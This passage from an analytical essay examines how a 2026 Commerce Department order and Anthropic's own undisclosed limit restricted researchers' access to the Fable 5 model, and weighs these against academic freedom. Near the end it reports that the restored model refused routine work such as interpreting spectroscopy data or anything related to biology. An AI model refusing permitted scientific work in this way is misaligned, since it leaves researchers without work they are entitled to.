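An Anthropic exercise suggests how large the disadvantage could become. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders estimated that the same plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a specialist. The exercise was small, Anthropic ran it on its own product, and the time saved is an estimate. But if the real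 advantage were even a tenth as large, a laboratory without access would have trouble keeping up with one that had it.

This is a better argument for public computing for universities, or for managed access on fair terms, than for a right against any particular firm. A right to Anthropic's model would raise awkward questions about price, quantity, and what happens if the company goes out of business. It would also be odd to say that professors had less academic freedom on 8 June, before Fable existed, than on 10 June.

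Researchers have a stronger claim on a company when they want to study the model rather than use it. Anthropic told the public that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Outsiders need to be able to test that, just as they needed to be able to test Microsoft's repaired screening software. Anthropic did bring in outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisation METR, but it chose them itself. Researchers are also entitled to honest treatment, which Anthropic denied them in its first version, although any paying customer could make the same complaint.

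The claim is stronger against the state, because Anthropic was willing to provide the model and researchers were willing to use it when the Commerce Department intervened. The government may have had a good reason, since universities accept controls on pathogens and explosives, but it owes the researchers an explanation. Its letter gave no specific details, so nobody can judge from it whether the order passed UNESCO's test for restrictions.

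Here are the two restrictions side by side:

| | Anthropic's limit | The Commerce Department's order |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it affected | People who asked for help with building frontier models | Foreign nationals on paper, all users in practice |
| Stated reason | It might speed up developers with weaker safeguards | National security, without specific details |
| Notice to users | A passage in a 319-page document | None before the shutdown |
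| What users still had | A weakened Fable 5, later Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's other models |
| How it ended | Anthropic made it visible and kept it | The department lifted it after Anthropic added safeguards |

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It was right to ask for that, but its own hidden limit would not have been transparent. Researchers could reasonably hold the company to the standard it set for the government.

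Even as a claim against the state, the case for violated academic freedom wasn't strong. The order didn't forbid a question, an opinion or a publication. Scientists had used Fable for only three days, so few can have had long projects that depended on it. A less noticed decision from the same month comes closer to what Condorcet feared. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials reportedly told the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. That withholds knowledge from citizens and scientists and makes an unexplained order like the one against Fable harder to challenge.

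### Where Anthropic's and the researchers' interests parted

Outside AI researchers and Anthropic had opposing aims on 9 June, but by the evening of 12 June both wanted Fable back. Anthropic gained independent experts who would say publicly that its model was safe enough, and the researchers gained an ally with lawyers and direct access to Lutnick. They could be allies without agreeing about the limit on AI research, which was still part of the product they were trying to restore.

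Their interests began to diverge again as the dispute wound down. On 26 June the department dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Foreign researchers at Anthropic could then use the more powerful model, but those at universities not on the list could not use even the restricted version.

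The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the controls ended after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic also added safeguards against the weakness that Amazon had found. Some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would now fall back to Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026). Anthropic was far better off with a more restricted Fable to sell than with none, but researchers still could not use Fable for requests that went to Opus 4.8.

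Evidence of how this affected working scientists is mostly anecdotal. Matt's Biodefense's *Five Things* (2026) reports that the restored model wouldn't do anything related to biology, or much data science. It even refused to interpret spectroscopy data, a routine task in chemistry. A reader of Lambert's newsletter who builds language models for genomes said they wouldn't even try Fable. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, warned that the limits would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had said that its limit on AI development was narrow and should leave most AI research unaffected. The complaints don't refute that, since most of them concern the biology safeguards. But together, the safeguards can keep someone who works on AI for biology from using much of what the model can do.

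The government intervened with OpenAI too, asking it to offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A laboratory that had switched from Fable to a competitor might therefore have met the same problem. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, feared that such orders would drive foreign users to Chinese models.

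Lambert concluded that researchers need open models, and companies made a similar case in their open-weights letter a month later. The events of June support part of that case. Managed access wouldn't have protected anyone from the Commerce Department, because the vetted users of Mythos 5 lost access too. Scientists who had downloaded a model's weights could have kept working with the same version all month. But if Amazon's finding had been as serious as officials feared, nobody could have taken those copies back. A laboratory can reduce its dependence at less risk by running what it can on older open models, whose dangers are better known, and using closed models only for work that needs them. If a company or government then cut it off, it would work more slowly but could still repeat its earlier experiments.
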